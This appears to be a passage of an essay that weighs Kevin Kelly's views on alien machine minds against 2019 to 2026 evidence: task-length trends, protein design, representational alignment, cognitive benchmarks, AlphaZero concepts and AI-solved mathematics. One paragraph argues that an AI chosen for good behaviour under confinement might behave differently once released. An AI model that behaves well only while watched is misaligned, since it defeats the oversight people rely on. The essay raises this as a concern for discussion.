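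These figures contradict Kelly's 2025 statement that AIs are "not compounding anywhere near exponential", unless he can show that task length is the wrong measure. They don't show that he misread the evidence available in 2017, since the series begins with models from 2019, and he did say that things could change.

He could make a decent case for that. Lewis argues that doubling the time horizon does not mean doubling ability. If it did, the small step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Perhaps ability rises in steady steps, as Kurzweil told Kelly, and the length of the tasks AIs can do multiplies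 with each step.

But this defense works against Kelly too. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a single scale to measure it on. If there is no such scale, the claim that AI's intelligence is not growing exponentially is as uninformative as the claim that it is, and Kelly can't use it to show that we have time. Machines' abilities are a better guide, and the software tasks they can do went from an hour's work to more than a day's in under two years.

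AIs are much less impressive outside such tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that AIs do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would all expect this unevenness.

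Some evidence also now bears on Kelly's doubts about machines that improve machines. He wrote in 2017 that thinking about intelligence wouldn't alone create more of it, because that also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. METR has since studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing the research. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Kelly may still be right that thinking alone isn't enough, but AIs can now also run many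 of the experiments.

Protein design directly tests his claim that a general machine can't outperform a specialized one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the figures. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, then specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target in the laboratory. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model, had reported 19%, though in a different experiment.

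There is an exception to Kelly's rule that a general machine can't outperform a specialized one. On a computed test of building proteins around a given structural feature, an unreleased general model from OpenAI succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialized model. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Laboratory work has not yet confirmed this result, and newer specialized models may do better than RFdiffusion. Kelly's rule makes most sense for machines of equal size and cost, and a general model may have far more resources. It can also use specialized models when it needs them, as GPT-6.2 did for its designs in the laboratory test.

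In a 2026 post, *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly now calls the leading models "generalists", but as a criticism, because he finds them average and would like a weirder AI of his own. He also writes that the computing needed for a given capability has halved roughly every eight months. What engineers get for their money has therefore grown exponentially, which weakens his argument that rising costs will hold AI back.

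### One AI or many

Kelly's more recent essays focus less on the limits of any one machine and more on the number of machines. In the 2025 memo he says that people already manage airplanes, toasters and rockets in different ways, and should do the same with different AIs. In *Swarm Intelligence*, which he posted in autumn 2026, he imagines the world in 50 years and thinks "one huge AI in the sky" is less likely than countless small ones, spread through cars, buildings and tools like a gas. Some would be about as smart as an insect and others geniuses at mathematics. Together they would form a superorganism more powerful than any of its parts.

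This is a reasonable guess about the future, but a poor reason not to worry. In 2017 Kelly took comfort in the idea that no single entity would surpass us at everything. But a swarm could surpass us at everything even if none of its members did, just as machines as a class already outdo us physically. Kelly expects the swarm to feel alien and to develop kinds of thinking that none of its members has. He says no company or government will control it and, though he named no dangers in 2015, he warns of sudden collapse, hostile agents and harm for which nobody can assign blame.

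The essay also comes closer than his earlier ones to answering the question of values. Kelly compares managing the swarm to gardening. People would plant many species of mind, fence them in with permissions and borders, and cultivate "the ones that behave well". Other AIs would act like an immune system against the bad ones. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a March 2026 essay in *Science*, likewise treats intelligence as plural and social, and its published summary calls for institutions that can govern people and AIs together.

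Gardening, or choosing AIs by their behavior, doesn't require anyone to understand an alien mind, which suits Kelly's view of how strange these minds will be. But it works only if good behavior in confinement predicts good behavior after release. Yudkowsky's smile-making machine would have passed every inspection while it was weak. Other AIs, acting as an immune system, might catch such a machine later if most of them had the right goals. But the gardener would have chosen those AIs by their behavior too.

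## Do the AIs built since 2015 think in ways people cannot?

Kelly's gardener would pick AIs by their behavior, without needing to know how they think. The Edge essay made the bolder claims that AIs think differently from us and that the most important ones will have thoughts that we can't. After nearly twelve years of new systems, we can test both.

Kelly did not foresee that the leading systems would learn from human writing. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and its makers then train it further to do tasks. Clark argued in the same Edge collection that machines learning from such material would acquire something like human concepts.

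Kelly now makes a similar argument in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, a recent post on The Technium. When people work out an argument in writing, he says, the choice and order of their words preserve some of their thinking. A good essay or scientific paper has a logical structure as well as correct grammar, and a model that learns to continue such texts picks up some of that logic, although nobody programmed it in. He therefore thinks a model can imitate human intelligence, at least in part, by imitating "human writing and conversation".

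Kelly says language models still lack intuition, continuous learning and "disruptive insight", and he suspects that making them bigger will bring diminishing returns. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, written in February 2026, he says that language models already greatly exceed people at reasoning from knowledge. Self-driving cars have some "world sense", a feel for how objects behave in space and time. But no AI learns continuously. A chatbot, unlike a human employee, forgets a correction by the next conversation. Kelly presents these three abilities as the makings of "something like a human intelligence", so he is now measuring machines against the human mix of abilities, which in 2015 he treated as a small part of what is possible.

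Kelly still values difference. In *New Units of Knowledge*, a post from November 2026, he predicts that giant AIs serving everyone will produce "abundant sameness", making difference scarce and valuable. This repeats his 2009 argument from scarcity, except that AIs are now what is overabundant.

### Do models organize the world as we do?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural networks' internal representations converge on a single representation of the world as the networks grow and take in more data, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If they are right, this would weaken Kelly's case, because any machine that understood the world well would understand it in roughly the same way, and the useful part of the space of possible minds would be small.

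Huh's team compared language models with image models, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the image model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest. A pair scored 0.4 if four of the ten matched, and the final score was the average over all pairs. Chance would give about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher.

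*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that the small collection made the models look more alike than they were. One pair scored 0.135 for agreement with 1,024 examples but 0.008 with 15 million. Two models can agree on a match in a small collection because it contains nothing closer. With more examples to choose from, the image model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches it with captions about the same make of car. The models agreed on broad categories but arranged the details differently.

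Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly defend the hypothesis in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They found that, with detailed captions written by people, newer and more capable language models still resemble image models more closely than older, weaker ones do. But the similarity scores only rose a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that learned from the same kind of data. If models that learn from text and from pictures of the same world differ this much, minds that learn from other things might still differ from ours, as Kelly expected.

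The comparisons above are all between models, but in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare models with people. They used electrodes to record the brain activity of ten epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast, then tried to predict those signals from the internal states of language models processing the same words. Larger models gave better predictions, though the improvement leveled off at around 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models were old, the most recent being Llama 2. Good predictions show that the brain and the model carry some of the same information about the words, but not that they process it in the same way.

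People and models also group objects similarly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who analyzed 4.7 million judgments about which object in a group is the odd one out. Two early models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, sorted 1,854 objects along dimensions that people can easily interpret, such as whether something is related to animals, and their sorting aligned strongly with people's. Like Koepke and colleagues, Du and colleagues found this similarity at the level of broad categories.

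### Do they answer as we do?

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of behavior, gave 50 language models 258 experiments that psychologists had already run on people, mostly about common sense, such as who deserves blame for a bad outcome. It measured R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers accounted for. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video, whereas each half of the human participants predicted the other half's answers with an R² above 0.9. Larger models did better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics and coding.

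These models differ from people, but that could be because they imitate people badly. Wu and colleagues considered whether the models diverged because they were better than us, and found no sign of it. On the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people got 79% right and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more its answers resembled theirs. The models' answers matched people's least closely on video, and Gemini's also matched poorly on physical reasoning. So at least some of the gap probably comes from a lack of what Kelly calls world sense, and is weak evidence of alien thought.

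Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found what looks more like a different way of thinking. They asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. A person given the word "art" might think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more word associations than people do and mentioned feelings and other inner states less often. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared the models' mix with people's for each word. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people.

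The people worked with German words and the models with English translations, which may explain some of this gap. But a second experiment with different words gave 0.33 against 0.91. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though different companies built them, and larger models were no more humanlike than smaller ones. This is about what we'd expect if language models were a species of mind in Kelly's sense.

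The models' way of thinking may still be closely related to people's. When researchers asked the models directly how strongly they related a word to qualities such as emotion, color and morality, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, not far below the human ceiling of 0.89. The models had most of the information but didn't mention it unprompted the way people do.

Kelly now leaves the question open. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, another recent post, he writes that nobody knows whether humans and machines share a universal ingredient of intelligence, or whether intelligence has one dimension or many. In 2017 he was sure it had many. He also hopes that AI will work like a microscope for the human mind, because researchers can take apart a machine in ways they can't take apart a brain. But what they learn will apply to us only as far as machines and brains work alike.

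### Unlike methods

A machine can reach the same answer as a person by a different process. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) concludes that language models often perform impressively with language but tend to process it differently from people, and that they mostly learn to reason less efficiently than people do.

The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs in ways people could hardly notice but that made a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, for example. They labeled each altered picture with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new classifier on the results. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabeled. Yet the new classifier recognized ordinary pictures far better than chance, so it must have learned from patterns that people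 don't see but that are real evidence of what is in a picture.

This supports Kelly's first claim better than his own example of face recognition does. It also explains how a very accurate machine can still make a mistake no person would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that people have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses too. A different kind of mind might find it just as strange that we learn language easily but find abstract logic hard, and that none of us can work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

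Chess AIs provide examples of both unfamiliar and humanlike thinking. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a model that plays at grandmaster level but drops closer to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the center, in the model's internal activity. Their best method was right about 80 to 85% of the time in the network's early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the model drifts toward "alien representations".

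That conclusion goes too far, because an accuracy near 50% means only that the human concepts have become hard to find, not that alien ones have replaced them. The late layers have to produce a move, and may drop information that is no longer needed. Something similar happens in language models. Hong and colleagues got their best match with the brain from the middle layers of the models they examined most closely, and Herbst and colleagues never found the best match between two models in their final layers.

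AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Clark expected machines to resemble us because they learn from our data, but AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Some ideas may be useful to any chess player, human or machine, which would fit the Platonic hypothesis better than Kelly's view.

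### Can people learn an alien idea?

AlphaZero had also learned things that people didn't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of this knowledge and teach it to human experts.

The researchers represented a concept as a vector *v*, a direction in the network's internal activity. In each position, AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play and chooses one. The researchers recorded the activity *z*⁺ along the chosen line and *z*⁻ along a worse one, then looked for a *v* with as few nonzero components as possible such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step. Such a vector represents something that the better line has more of.

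Schut and colleagues then discarded any concept that human games could account for, or that didn't help another AI improve when it was shown examples. From the rest they made chess puzzles for four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They report that all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after trying some puzzles and studying its solutions, but they call the study preliminary.

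In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are attacking Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin a slow regrouping on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only way to keep the advantage.

The experiment had only four participants. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster could have improved a little by learning to expect odd moves. And because the researchers had removed the concepts that another AI couldn't learn, the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught to people.

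Still, "what humans can't think" can mean either ideas people don't come up with on their own or ideas they can't understand. The grandmasters hadn't found these plans themselves, but they could follow them once they saw them, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated them. Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that human players have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, which would make AlphaZero more like a very original player than an extraterrestrial.

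### The mathematics of 2026

Kelly said in 2015 that some problems might need minds unlike ours. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, since people have tried and failed to solve them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or advanced roughly one in eleven.

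In early December, the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the post with the results, counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 through 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

These results count against Kelly's view that language models lack disruptive insight, unless the most famous open problems needed less insight than mathematicians thought. They also support his 2015 prediction that machines would solve problems people hadn't.

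They are weaker evidence that the machines think in ways we can't. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. If an AI worked mainly by tireless search, we might expect it to be unusually good at finding them. AIs can also make the same mistakes as people. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, a mistake students commonly make.

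A similar mix of results doesn't prove a similar method. But some of these problems may have gone unsolved only because people lacked the time to work on them, and a system that can try 4,000 problems is much less limited by time. As with Facebook's face recognition, a difference in scale is easy to mistake for a different kind of thinking. A correct AI proof would be better evidence for Kelly if expert mathematicians studied it for years and still couldn't follow the idea behind it.

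### What a proof checker settles

Kelly expected people to have trouble accepting an alien mind's answers. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a proof checker can read, according to the Xena Project, a blog about the checker Lean. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The check is the same whether the author is a person, a language model or a mind unlike either.

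The reader no longer has to follow the argument but still has to read the theorem and its definitions. Suppose a file is meant to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" accidentally includes every positive whole number. Then any even number *n* is the sum of the "primes" 1 and *n* − 1, and the checker will accept a proof of something trivial. But definitions are usually much shorter than proofs, and people can check them without understanding how the machine thinks.

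With proof checkers, mathematicians can largely resolve Kelly's worry about whether to believe the answer. They can't yet do this for the papers that came without code, which somebody has to read in the ordinary way or translate into code. Checking a proof also doesn't show why a theorem is true, which mathematicians want to understand partly so they can use the idea on the next problem.

Schut's grandmasters came to understand some of AlphaZero's plans, but nobody gave them a proof that the plans were best, so their only evidence was how well AlphaZero played. A mathematician with a checked but baffling proof, by contrast, is certain that the result is true but would need something like the grandmasters' lessons to understand why.

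Kelly's examples in 2015 came from physics, where a proof checker such as Lean can do less than in mathematics. If an alien mind produced a theory of quantum gravity, Lean could confirm that the theory's predictions followed from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions were true of our universe. Physicists would have to test the predictions, and some of the effects may be far too small to detect with any instrument they know how to build.
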